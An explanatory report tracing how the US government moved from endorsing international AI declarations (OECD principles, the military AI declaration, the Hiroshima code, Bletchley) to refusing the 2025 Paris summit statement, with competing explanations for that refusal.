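# How the US government's stance on international AI declarations shifted, 2019–2025

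## What did the United States endorse in 2019, and why?

Between 2019 and 2024 the United States endorsed a series of international statements on artificial intelligence (AI), several of which it had drafted or led. In February 2025 it refused to sign the statement at the AI Action Summit in Paris, where Vice President JD Vance set out the second Trump administration's views. Michael Kratsios, the White House official who had presented the American case for the earliest of these statements, later described Vance's purpose as moving the conversation "from safety to opportunity" (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026).

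### What a non-binding text commits a government to

A non-binding declaration is a text in which governments state shared principles or intentions without creating duties under international law. The wording usually shows whether a text is binding. In its *Guidance on Non-Binding Documents*, the US State Department advises negotiators to avoid "shall", "agree" and "undertake", and to write "should" or "intend to" instead. A government that ignores a non-binding declaration may still suffer politically when others remind it of what it endorsed.

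Governments often prefer non-binding texts. In slides published by the Council of Europe, the legal scholar Oona Hathaway mentions the wish to avoid international enforcement and the domestic legal hurdles to a binding agreement. In the United States, the highest hurdle is the Senate. Stephen Mulligan explains in *International Law and Agreements* (2023), a Congressional Research Service study, that a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators. The executive branch claims authority to agree to non-binding texts without Congress.

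That claim rests on Article II of the Constitution, which sets out the president's powers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026), the State Department cited only Article II in the legal justifications it published for non-binding instruments through July 2026. Mulligan notes that a president who can make a political commitment alone can also withdraw from it alone. Congress has long disputed how far this authority reaches, especially where a promise involves troops. Since 2023, the State Department has had to report significant non-binding instruments to Congress, but the requirement doesn't give legislators a veto. It did not cover the 2019 and 2020 texts, which predate it.

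Four kinds of act recur in the American record on AI, and the Senate has no part in any of them.

Adhering to a recommendation of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based group of mostly wealthy democracies, is the most formal kind of endorsement covered here. The OECD's governing Council can adopt decisions, which bind every member that does not abstain, or recommendations, which are not binding. The notes to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describe a recommendation as a "political commitment" and say adherents are expected to "do their best" to carry it out.

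The Group of Seven (G7) consists of the United States, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United Kingdom. It works by consensus, so each government can delay or weaken a sentence it dislikes. Because G7 texts are normally issued in the name of all seven governments, without individual signatures, each government also shares political responsibility for them.

A government endorses a declaration by adding its name to a list. For summit statements, people often call this "signing", but it creates no treaty obligation. The government's commitments depend entirely on the text, and other governments can still go ahead if one refuses.

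Every member state has a vote in the United Nations General Assembly, which can also adopt a resolution without a vote if no state objects. Its resolutions on subjects like AI are recommendations. Supporting one puts a government's position on record but creates no agreement to withdraw from later. A new president can still instruct American diplomats to oppose the next resolution.

### The OECD AI Principles

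On 22 May 2019, 42 countries signed up to what OECD (2019) called the first intergovernmental policy guidelines on AI. The signatories were the OECD's 36 members at the time and Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania. More than 50 experts from governments, companies, trade unions, universities and civil society had done the preparatory work in four meetings, one of them at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

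The OECD text of 2019 contains five principles, addressed mainly to the organizations and individuals that build, deploy or operate AI:

1. *Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being.* AI should benefit "people and the planet", for example by including underrepresented populations, reducing economic, social and gender inequalities, and protecting natural environments.
2. *Human-centered values and fairness.* Those who run AI systems should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, and should keep safeguards such as the capacity for a human to decide.
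3. *Transparency and explainability.* People should know when they are dealing with an AI system, and anyone it affects adversely should be able to challenge the outcome.
4. *Robustness, security and safety.* Systems should work properly in normal use and under foreseeable misuse. Their operators should keep track of data and decisions, and manage risks throughout a system's life.
5. *Accountability.* Developers and operators should answer for the proper functioning of their systems, according to their roles.

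In 2019 the first Trump administration accepted the words "inclusive" and "sustainable" in the heading of the first principle. It also accepted an explicit reference to gender inequality. Both words were in dispute in 2025, when the United States refused to endorse the "Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet".

Five recommendations to governments follow. Governments should invest in research and open datasets, build the digital infrastructure that AI needs, and adopt policies that encourage innovation, if necessary by letting developers try out systems under controlled conditions. They should also prepare workers for a changing labor market and cooperate across borders, including on technical standards and common ways of measuring progress.

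The text has no mechanism for verification, meaning a way for others to check whether a government or company does what it said it would. It only instructs an OECD committee to monitor implementation and report within five years. In its report to ministers, OECD (2024) explained that it asks national contact points twice a year to describe their countries' AI policies in a survey. By January 2024 its database held 1,020 initiatives from 70 jurisdictions, 850 of them from the adherents and the European Union. The report concluded that adherents were implementing the recommendation. But a count of policies that governments themselves describe is weak evidence of compliance, and it reveals little about how companies behave.

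### Why the first Trump administration agreed

Kratsios, then deputy assistant to the president for technology policy, presented the American position in Paris on 21 May 2019, the day before the principles were adopted. LittleSis, a public database on people in power, has the text of his speech in an entry titled *Referenced in g7 oecd talk Executive Order 13859*. He described the principles as partly American work, drafted with "our strong international partners" in the G7 and the OECD. He said "America and like-minded democracies" would commit to common principles on AI for the first time.

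Kratsios nonetheless spent much of the speech warning against regulation. He argued that "onerous and duplicative" rules would give authoritarian governments a competitive edge. He cautioned against "speculating too much on perceived harms that have not come to fruition", and he wanted policy to follow evidence, which he believed only innovation could supply. He evidently saw no conflict between these views and the document he had come to support.

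One reason is that the recommendations to governments do favor innovation and competition. Another is that Kratsios read the text selectively. He said it called for "flexible, light touch policy environments", which was his own phrase, and committed to "free, fair, and reciprocal markets", which it never mentions. His summary left out reducing inequality and protecting the environment, both part of the first principle. In a later account of its AI policy, the White House similarly said that the principles reflected the priorities of the American AI Initiative, such as removing barriers to innovation and funding long-term research. President Donald Trump had launched the initiative by executive order in February 2019.

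Still, nobody in the administration seems to have been embarrassed by "inclusive growth." In *U.S. Joins with OECD in Adopting Global AI Principles* (2019), Fiona Alexander, a Commerce Department official, listed it first among the principles and expressed no reservations.

Alexander also openly explained the choice of the OECD. She wrote that its members share democratic values and that the United States could "continue to promote a pro-innovation agenda" there. China is not a member. MIT Technology Review's *America and its economic allies announce a democratic vision for AI* already drew a contrast with Chinese practice, especially face recognition and the surveillance of ethnic groups.

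OECD staff added a motive that the American statements leave out. According to an official cited in National Observer's *Forty-two countries adopt principles for artificial intelligence* (2019), the United States wanted to keep some control over international agreements on technology and worried that Europeans had become the world's rule-setters since the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law. Anne Carblanc, head of the OECD's digital policy division, said the Americans had made compromises throughout the negotiation. This account is not the Americans' own, but it fits well with Alexander's remark about venue, because a government that helps to write a text can keep it mild.

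The same spring, the administration declined to support the Christchurch Call, a non-binding appeal against online extremism led by New Zealand and France, as Pressman and Lashinsky (2019) noted in *Data Sheet—Trump’s Smart Move on Artificial Intelligence*. A text's lack of legal force was evidently not enough to win American support.

### The G20 and the Global Partnership on AI

The principles gained wider support within three weeks. Trade and digital ministers of the G20 (2019), a group of major economies that includes China, met in Tsukuba, Japan, on 8 and 9 June. They attached the OECD text to their joint statement as "non-binding" principles. They supported the five principles but only "took note" of the five recommendations to governments, which in diplomatic language means acknowledging a text without backing it. The ministers also agreed that responsible AI could help advance the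 UN's Sustainable Development Goals.

The White House considered this a success because it extended the principles' reach. But it also weakened the argument Kratsios had made in Paris, because the annex that China accepted includes the line about respecting "the rule of law, human rights and democratic values". If Beijing could agree to that line without changing its surveillance practices, the line did little to separate democracies from authoritarian states.

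The United States was more reluctant to join an international AI organization than to endorse the OECD principles. In December 2018, Canada and France announced an international panel on AI, modeled on the UN's climate science panel. *The World Has a Plan to Rein in AI* (Simonite, 2020) reported that a year later the United States was the only G7 government not backing the project, by then called the Global Partnership on AI. Although its advice would not be binding, Lynne Parker, the White House's deputy chief technology officer, told WIRED that the group "could be too heavy-handed" and might duplicate the OECD's work. She cited the OECD principles as an example of a text that was not too restrictive.

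The United States gave way and joined the partnership in May 2020, while it held the G7 presidency. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Serve Democracy* (2020), published in The Wall Street Journal the day before the ministers met, Kratsios presented the partnership as an answer to the Chinese Communist Party, which he accused of using AI to punish critics of its response to the coronavirus. The terms had also changed. Kratsios said in the Associated Press's *US Joins International AI Panel* that American negotiators had insisted the partnership would not become "a standard-setting or policy-making body". The United States and 14 other nations founded the partnership, according to Carnegie Mellon University, one of whose professors joined as an American expert.

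Parker's objection and Kratsios's condition both suggest that American officials worried less about a document's legal status than about what a permanent body might later do with it.

### What came of the principles

The OECD has revised its recommendation twice. The 2019 version defined an AI system as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". That definition suited a program that scores loan applications better than one that writes text. In November 2023 the Council adopted a new definition, under which a system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", including "content". The system's objectives may be explicit or implicit, so they need not be written down.

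The second revision, in May 2024, was more substantive. The OECD added passages on disinformation and on ways to override, repair or shut down a system that risks causing undue harm, and it inserted "environmental sustainability" into the first principle. The OECD now counts 47 adherents to the recommendation.

The definition of an AI system is the most widely adopted part of the OECD recommendation. The OECD reported in 2024 that the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI had both adopted the 2023 wording. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology used a related OECD scheme for classifying AI systems in its voluntary framework for managing AI risks.

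Critics nevertheless doubted from the start that the principles would constrain anyone. Pressman and Lashinsky called them "mostly fluffy stuff", though they thought joining was plainly better than staying out. Some adherents later said in an OECD questionnaire that the principles were so high-level and wide-ranging that officials struggled to turn them into practical measures. Several added that the principles could not deal with the risks of AI without further government measures, such as regulation.

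Defenders answer that texts of this kind take effect slowly, by influencing later laws. Project DISCO, a technology policy site, cites the OECD's 1980 privacy guidelines, which underlie many later privacy laws in the United States, Europe and Asia. A shared definition of an AI system is useful sooner, because a company that sells the same software in several countries can apply one test of whether it counts as AI, and legislators can start from wording that other governments already accept.

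This benefit is real but limited, because a definition settles only which products a law covers. The legislature that passes the law sets the duties, and for the AI Act that legislature was European. If the OECD official was right about American motives in 2019, the United States joined partly because it was worried about European rule-setting, and the OECD, which it chose as a counterweight, later supplied the EU with a definition for the AI Act.

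## What did the United States sign and lead in 2023 and 2024?

In 2019 and 2020, American officials worked to keep international AI texts mild and international AI bodies weak. Under President Joe Biden, who took office in 2021, the United States still preferred non-binding texts, but it wrote or led more of them, and they dealt with more alarming subjects, including weapons and catastrophic accidents.

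### The Political Declaration on military AI

On 16 February 2023, the State Department presented a draft declaration on the military use of AI in The Hague, at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), a series that the Netherlands started. IET's *Global summit calls for responsible use of AI in the military* quotes Bonnie Jenkins, the under secretary of state for arms control, as saying, "We invite all states to join us in implementing international norms."

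Depp (2024), in *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism*, writes that the February draft mostly restated American policy documents and that at first no other government publicly signed it. Negotiators then haggled over individual words for months. They changed a promise of "deliberate steps" against bias to "proactive steps" and added a warning about automation bias, the tendency of people to trust a machine too readily.

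They also dropped the draft's most consequential sentence, which called for human control over every action critical to a decision to use nuclear weapons. Many governments thought that agreeing to constrain nuclear weapons would legitimize them. Depp regretted the loss, but American policy did not change, because the United States had already made the same commitment in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review and in a joint statement with France and the United Kingdom.

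The November 2023 version of the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* sets out ten measures in two pages. Under the declaration, an army that wants software to pick out enemy vehicles in drone footage, for example, should first define explicitly what the software is for. It should take steps, such as a legal review, to make sure the planned use complies with international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. Senior officials should oversee development and deployment because a mistake could have serious consequences. Engineers should test the software rigorously throughout its life, and if it keeps learning in service, they should check that its safety features have not degraded. Operators should receive enough training to know its limits. The army should also be able to detect unintended behavior and respond, for example by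 switching the system off.

Steene and Jenks (2023) note in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* that the measures apply to far more than weapons, including software for payroll, recruitment and intelligence. Shawn Steene, a Pentagon adviser on autonomous weapons, had helped develop the declaration. He and Chris Jenks, a legal adviser to the US Army, link several measures to existing Pentagon rules. The measure on bias comes from the department's ethical principles for AI, which it adopted while Donald Trump was president. The United States was therefore asking other countries to accept standards that it had largely set for itself.

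Steene and Jenks also stress that the declaration adds no obligations under international law and gives nobody outside a country's defense establishment the right to audit its development methods or data sources. It asks that the country's own defense personnel be able to audit them. Endorsing governments state that they will "release appropriate information regarding their implementation of these measures", but each decides for itself what is appropriate.

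Endorsements rose quickly once the nuclear sentence was gone. Vice President Kamala Harris announced on 1 November 2023 that 30 countries had joined the American commitment, though Steene and Jenks put the total that day at 32. On 13 November, a U.S. State Department press release, *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023), listed 45 governments besides the United States. Vergun (2023), in *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*, gave a total of 47 on 22 November. By the end of 2024 the total was 58, according to Palayer and Bruun (2025) in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

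China is not on the State Department's list of 13 November. Wang, in *US-led AI declaration on responsible military use sees 45 countries join*, called it "notably absent". China did support a separate statement issued by the Hague summit in February 2023, and it signed the Bletchley Declaration on civilian AI that November. Russia did not join the American declaration either. Depp counted India, Pakistan and Israel, all of which have nuclear weapons, among the countries that had not signed by March 2024.

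That month delegates from 60 countries met near Washington to discuss how to put the measures into practice. Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push* (2024) reported that 46 of the countries had endorsed the declaration and 14 were observers. The delegates set up three working groups. The United States and Bahrain led the group on testing and technical safeguards, Canada and Portugal led the one on training and documentation, and Austria led the one on legal reviews and senior oversight. Pentagon staff demonstrated an online toolkit for checking AI projects against ethical principles. In October 2024 supporters of the declaration presented their work at a side event at the United Nations.

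Madeline Mortelmans, a senior Pentagon official, told Breaking Defense after the March meeting that the declaration was "not just a piece of paper". The working groups are some evidence for her view, since governments that wanted only a gesture had no need to send officials to a two-day meeting on implementation. But the governments met in private, so outsiders could learn little about whether any military had changed its practices.

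### The Hiroshima Code of Conduct

The G7's October 2023 code is addressed to organizations, mainly companies, that build the most advanced AI systems. Japan, which held the G7 presidency that year, began the work at the Hiroshima summit in May in response to the rapid spread of generative AI. The United States contributed partly by providing a model for the code. In *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct*, the American developer Inflection AI noted that the code built on commitments companies had made at the White House in July.

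The *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* lists 11 voluntary actions. Before releasing a system, a developer should look for risks through internal and independent testing, including red-teaming, in which testers try to make the system misbehave. The risks include cyberattacks, models that copy themselves, discrimination, disinformation, and help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. After release, the developer should watch for vulnerabilities and misuse.

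Five more actions concern openness and security. Developers should publish reports on the abilities and limits of each significant new system, share information about incidents, disclose their policies for managing risk, protect their models from theft, and help users recognize AI-generated content, for example with watermarks. The last four cover safety research, work on problems such as climate change and health, technical standards, and the protection of personal data and intellectual property.

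Much of this is loosely worded. *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (2024), which proposed a standard format for such disclosures, found that government transparency requirements in general lacked detail. They did not specify how precisely developers must report figures or how they should present test results.

The G7 governments had promised in the code to develop monitoring tools, and in 2024 they assigned that work to the OECD. After a pilot that summer, the OECD opened a public reporting scheme on 7 February 2025, four days before the United States refused to endorse the Paris statement. Organizations answer a questionnaire, initially 39 questions long, and the OECD publishes their answers.

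The OECD's public list shows 25 reports in 2025 and 35 more in 2026 up to 19 November. Several organizations filed in both years, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The list also includes a preparatory school in South Korea. Meta, which had helped shape the questionnaire, did not file in 2025. In May 2026, the OECD launched a simpler version meant to attract smaller firms and announced that more than 50 companies had pledged to take part (OECD, 2026).

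Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, reviewed the first 24 reports and surveyed potential readers. They found the reports useful but hard to compare. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organizations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one concentrated on specific models. Some wrote as developers of AI and others as users of it. A customer comparing two companies would often have had no common basis for judging which tested its models more thoroughly.

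One reason is that the companies were writing for different readers. Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi (2025), in *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework*, interviewed staff at 11 of the first 19 organizations to report. Some wrote mainly for international bodies or regulators, others for business customers or the general public. Many also said that preparing the report helped internally by making departments coordinate. When the researchers showed participants a sample ranking of the reports, some objected strongly. The OECD's summary of the first round, *G7 AI transparency reporting*, gives the companies' argument that a ranking could penalize honesty and drive participants away.

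The OECD states on the scheme's website that it does not review or verify what organizations submit. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, considers the 2026 version an improvement but notes that a company could describe its risk management process without naming any of the risks it faces. Unlike the OECD's earlier surveys of national AI policies, the scheme at least concerns what companies do, though it still depends on their descriptions of themselves.

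### Bletchley, Seoul and the United Nations

British Prime Minister Rishi Sunak hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The summit focused on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The UK government (2023) announced that the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, had agreed to the resulting declaration.

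*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) begins with the benefits of AI and welcomes efforts to promote "inclusive economic growth, sustainable development and innovation". It is better known for warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm", a phrase Chambers highlighted in Technology Record. The governments affirmed that developers of frontier AI have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety. They encouraged developers to be open about their plans to measure and reduce dangerous capabilities, especially to prevent "misuse and issues of control".

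China's signature gave the declaration a wider reach than any other text on frontier AI, but committed Beijing to very little. On the summit's second day, a smaller group backed a more practical statement about testing new models, in which governments and developers recognized the importance of working together. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the participants as ten countries, including the United States but not China, along with the European Union and ten AI developers.

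The first of the summit's three main results was a set of public bodies that test AI models. The United Kingdom launched its AI Safety Institute around the time of the summit, and Harris announced an American one on 1 November. In November 2024 the United States hosted the first meeting of an international network of such institutes in San Francisco.

The summit also commissioned a scientific review of frontier AI's capabilities and risks, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. An interim version appeared in May 2024 and the first full *International AI Safety Report* in January 2025. The report gave governments a shared account of the evidence, including where experts disagree.

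The third result was a further summit, in Seoul in May 2024, where the United States, nine other countries and the European Union endorsed a declaration on "safe, innovative and inclusive" AI. Sixteen companies, one of them Chinese, separately promised to publish frameworks explaining which severe risks they would consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those limits. These promises went further than the Bletchley text because outsiders can check whether a company has published a framework, although it is much harder for them to check whether the company follows it.

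In March 2024, two months before Seoul, the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus an American-led resolution on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development. American diplomats had left out military uses to make consensus possible. "We made a purposeful choice," a senior official said in a briefing quoted by Breaking Defense, adding that there were other places to discuss them. The resolution shows how far the Biden administration was willing to use multilateralism, which means settling matters through bodies or texts open to many states. It also shows a drawback of that approach, since a text that every government can accept has to avoid the most contested uses of the technology.

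### Why the Biden administration preferred voluntary texts

Harris made the administration's case at the US Embassy in London on the day the Bletchley summit opened, arguing that "technology with global impact deserves global action" (White House, *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). She wanted nations to share a common set of understandings, and she hoped that American domestic policies would serve as a model for them. Her broad definition of AI safety covered both AI-assisted bioweapons and an elderly man losing his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm.

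Harris presented voluntary commitments as an interim measure for civilian AI until lawmakers acted. She called the companies' commitments "an initial step toward a safer AI future" and asked Congress for legislation, warning that without regulation some firms would put profit before their customers and the public.

The reasoning on military AI was different. Steene and Jenks list official goals that include preserving states' right to self-defense and their ability to develop and use military AI. The United States had long resisted a full ban on autonomous weapons and, as Depp explains, offered "responsible use" as the alternative. On military AI, Washington wanted a non-binding text as the final outcome, not as a step toward a treaty.

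Mallory Stewart, the State Department's assistant secretary for arms control, told Breaking Defense that the declaration let governments discuss their difficulties together and work on concrete implementation. Mortelmans said that the United States could also learn from other countries' experience, such as Ukraine's use of AI in war. A voluntary declaration suits that kind of exchange because governments can admit shortcomings without admitting that they broke the law.

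### Verification and the case for binding rules

The plainest objection to all three main documents is that nobody could verify compliance. Endorsers of the Political Declaration on military AI audit themselves, the OECD does not check the Hiroshima reports, and the Bletchley Declaration only encourages openness. Depp raised a related problem with the military declaration, writing that talking only to governments that already agree was "simply writing down an existing norm". China and Russia, the countries whose conduct most worried American planners, had not endorsed the declaration.

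Supporters replied that shared methods have to come before outside checks. Matthew Kuan Johnson, who designed the Pentagon's toolkit, wanted to move from principles to tests and benchmarks that a government could use to show it was following those principles. Bogen and colleagues made a similar case for company reports. They argued that publication alone is unlikely to ensure good risk management, but that it can reveal which risks a company takes seriously and help the industry settle on common terms. These are reasonable arguments for a first stage, but they answer the objection only if outside checks follow.

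A second worry is that voluntary texts take the pressure off governments to agree on binding ones. The clearest test is the discussion of autonomous weapons in Geneva, which began in 2013 under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In 2024 UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a binding instrument by the end of 2026, and West African states called for urgent negotiations. According to Palayer and Bruun, American diplomats in Geneva that year disputed that existing law prohibits weapons whose behavior cannot be explained and traced to someone responsible. The United States was more willing to recommend standards of this kind than to accept that the law required them. In the Political Declaration, it had supported development methods that are transparent to its own personnel and that they can audit.

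The declaration did not cause the deadlock in the Geneva talks, which were ten years old when it appeared and had still not produced an agreed definition of an autonomous weapon. Its endorsers also pledged to promote the measures "without prejudice to ongoing discussions on related subjects in other fora". At most, the declaration gave governments that disliked the idea of a treaty something else to support.

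The evidence for delay is even weaker for civilian AI. The G7 asked companies to follow the Hiroshima code "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches". The European Union did develop such an approach, adopting its AI Act in 2024 after France, Germany and Italy had all backed the code. Congress passed no comparable law before Biden left office, so the voluntary commitments that Harris had called a first step remained the main restraint on frontier developers in the United States.

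## Why did the United States refuse to sign the Paris statement?

Much of Biden's domestic AI policy rested on an executive order, which his successor could revoke without Congress. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, three weeks before the Paris summit.

### Two executive orders in January 2025

On 20 January 2025, the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) revoked 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda, including his AI order. The preamble doesn't mention AI, but it attacks "diversity, equity, and inclusion" and "climate extremism", so the new administration was unlikely to welcome a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI.

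Three days later, Trump signed a second order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). Its stated policy is to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", with systems free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". Trump gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan. He also told them to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, so that agencies could suspend, revise or rescind whatever obstructed the new policy.

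Neither order mentions international declarations on AI. The action plan was not due until July, so Vance went to Paris with a clear national goal but no published policy on such declarations.

### What the Paris statement contained

France and India co-chaired the summit on 10 and 11 February. *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, contrasts the 100 people admitted to Bletchley with the more than 1,000 who came to Paris. It also describes a deliberate French shift in focus from safety to innovation, investment and AI adoption.

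The statement, in the version published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), lists six priorities:

1. Making AI more accessible, to reduce digital divides.
2. Making AI safe and secure, ethical, inclusive, open, transparent and worthy of trust, with regard to "international frameworks".
3. Helping innovation to thrive while avoiding market concentration.
4. Encouraging uses of AI that benefit workers and labor markets.
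5. Making AI "sustainable for people and the planet".
6. Strengthening international cooperation, to promote coordination in international governance.

The statement's practical steps are modest. A group of founding members launched a platform to support public-interest AI projects, for example with data, computing power and technical help. The signatories welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use, run with the International Energy Agency, and called for a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs.

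The signatories presented their efforts as a way to speed up progress toward the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. They also reaffirmed a commitment to start a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Both ideas came from the Global Digital Compact, which the UN General Assembly had adopted in 2024. Gender equality appears once in the statement, in a list of subjects for "global reflection" that also includes linguistic diversity, consumer protection and intellectual property.

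The statement has only one short paragraph on safety. It commends the Bletchley and Seoul summits, notes the voluntary commitments made there, and promises more work on transparency and on AI's risks to "information integrity". It contains no warning of catastrophic harm like the one in the Bletchley Declaration. In Seoul, governments had agreed to identify thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. The news site Transformer pointed out in *Leaked* that the Paris draft did not mention the thresholds.

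The first published list of signatories, from 11 February 2025, contains 58 countries, including China, India, Japan and Canada, as well as the European Union and the African Union Commission. CSIS soon counted 61 countries and regional blocs. The United States and the United Kingdom were the most prominent countries that did not sign. Israel and Saudi Arabia, which had both endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, are also missing from the first list, although absence alone does not prove that they refused to sign.

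### What Vance told the summit

Vance spoke for about fifteen minutes. Vance (2025), in *Remarks*, began by explaining that he had not come to discuss AI safety, "the title of the conference a couple of years ago", but AI opportunity. He then made four points:

1. The administration would keep American AI technology the "gold standard" and make the United States the preferred partner of other countries.
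2. Excessive regulation could kill the industry "just as it's taking off".
3. AI must remain free from ideological bias, and American AI must not become a tool for censorship.
4. AI policy should favor workers, because AI would make them more productive and would never replace them.

His sharpest criticism was of European digital law. He complained that the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, made American companies police "so-called misinformation", and that the General Data Protection Regulation burdened small firms with endless legal costs. He warned that America "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments putting more pressure on American technology companies. He did not name the AI Act, the EU law most relevant to the summit.

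Vance also distrusted calls for safety rules because, he argued, the people who demand the most aggressive regulation are very often those who already have an advantage in the market. He said politicians should therefore ask whether a rule that a dominant company requests would benefit the public or the company. This is a serious argument, since a large firm can spread the cost of compliance over far more customers than a start-up can. It is a reason to scrutinize each proposed rule, but it doesn't show that safety rules are unnecessary. Vance conceded near the end of his speech that concerns about safety did not all "go out the window".

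Vice President JD Vance did not name China, but he warned against buying cheap technology from authoritarian regimes, which he compared to "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". He said the administration would protect American AI and chips from theft and work with allies to keep adversaries from acquiring dangerous capabilities.

Vance asked for "international regulatory regimes" that would foster AI rather than strangle it, and said the United States did not want to act alone. He never mentioned the Paris statement, the United Nations, or the words "inclusive" and "sustainable". Some of his positions were close to those in the statement, which also supports innovation, expresses concern about dominant companies and calls for AI to benefit workers.

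### What officials and reporters said about the refusal

The US government gave no official reason at the time. *Vance tells Europeans that heavy regulation could kill AI*, a Reuters article by Dastin and Melander, reported that the United States and Britain had declined to sign the statement "without saying why". Britain gave an explanation later that day. Information about American objections comes from press reports, which rely on unnamed officials or don't identify their sources.

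A Financial Times report, preserved as Unique Tokens' *US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on AI*, quoted Vance's speech but no American explanation of the refusal. Its account of the American objections came from an official of a country that had signed, who was present during the talks and said that language about multilateralism had put the Americans off.

A Times report, copied in Storyfa's *UK and US snub France by refusing to sign AI summit declaration*, said the Trump administration opposed "inclusive and sustainable" AI. It added that American negotiators had pushed to remove such language, including the phrase about international frameworks. In RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh recalled another Times report that the United States had insisted the text not mention existential risk, the environmental impact of AI or the United Nations.

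Comparing drafts helps to test these accounts. The final text matches, almost word for word, both the 30 January draft that Transformer published and the version that EU governments received on 7 February in the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). It kept the references to the UN, the environment and inclusion, so if American negotiators demanded their removal in the last days before the summit, France did not agree.

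Only the reported demand about existential risk matches the final text, and the match is poor evidence of American influence. The text already omitted the subject on 30 January, and the French organizers had their own reason to leave it out, since Anne Bouverot, who led the summit for France, had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction".

### Five explanations

Vance's speech most directly suggests that the United States refused to sign because the administration disliked regulation. In *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*, Hallam (2025) quoted the speech to explain the refusal. In the Reuters report, Russell Wald of Stanford University said that, in the administration's thinking, "safety equals regulation" and regulation means a lost opportunity.

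But the statement imposed no duty on any company and did not mention either of the European laws that Vance attacked. Kratsios had made similar complaints about burdensome rules in Paris in 2019, the day before the United States endorsed the OECD principles. The best argument for this explanation is that the statement acknowledged the EU's work on AI and asked for "international frameworks" to be taken into account, which an American official could have read as approval of European rules. But Vance did not make that connection, and the reported objection to "international frameworks" could just as easily reflect distrust of international bodies.

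That distrust is a second explanation, and it has more support in the statement itself. The statement included a promise to start a UN dialogue and a UN panel, and a government that wanted to limit the UN's role had reason to object to that. The new administration was also turning away from international bodies in other fields. Worldcrunch listed the Paris climate agreement, the World Health Organization and the UN Human Rights Council among Trump's targets, and concluded, "The problem isn't the language — it's the worldview." During Trump's first term, American officials had joined the Global Partnership on AI only after making sure that it would not set policy.

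The Financial Times report rests on a single unnamed official from another government, who may have heard only part of the American case. Vance also asked for friendlier international regimes, which is hard to reconcile with opposing them in principle. Kratsios was much clearer a year later when he said the administration would "totally reject global governance of AI", but he did not give that as the reason for the Paris refusal.

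A third possibility is that the administration objected mainly to the wording. CSIS also reported American discomfort with references to inclusivity, diversity and environmental challenges. City AM's *UK and US refuse to sign AI summit agreement* mentioned unease among American officials about phrases such as "sustainable and inclusive AI". These reports fit the January orders well. The word "inclusive" appears in the statement's title and four more times in its text, and by then the president had denounced "inclusion" as part of a "dangerous" hierarchy.

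Some of the offending words had a different meaning in context. "Diversity" referred to the range of organizations in the AI industry and to languages, and "inclusive" often meant giving poorer countries access to the technology. Trump's first administration had accepted inclusive growth and sustainable development in the 2019 OECD principles. But the words had become more politically charged by 2025, so the US objection could still have been sincere.

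The wording and multilateralism explanations have the most direct reporting behind them, and they lead to different expectations. If the administration disliked only the wording, it could endorse another broad statement without those words. If it objected to the forum, American diplomats would keep opposing UN bodies even when the UN's language was mild.

Rivalry with China was on Vance's mind. In January the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a powerful reasoning model for anyone to download, and Nvidia's shares had fallen 17 percent. Worldcrunch reported that Vance left an official dinner on Monday evening just before Chinese Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing began to speak. The statement's emphasis on open AI models could also have been unwelcome to a government worried about open Chinese models.

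Yet the United States had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration alongside China. American officials also reportedly asked for changes to the Paris text, which France hoped all the major powers would sign, and none of the reported changes concerned China. Rivalry with China may have made refusing more attractive, but it explains little about why Washington objected to these particular sentences.

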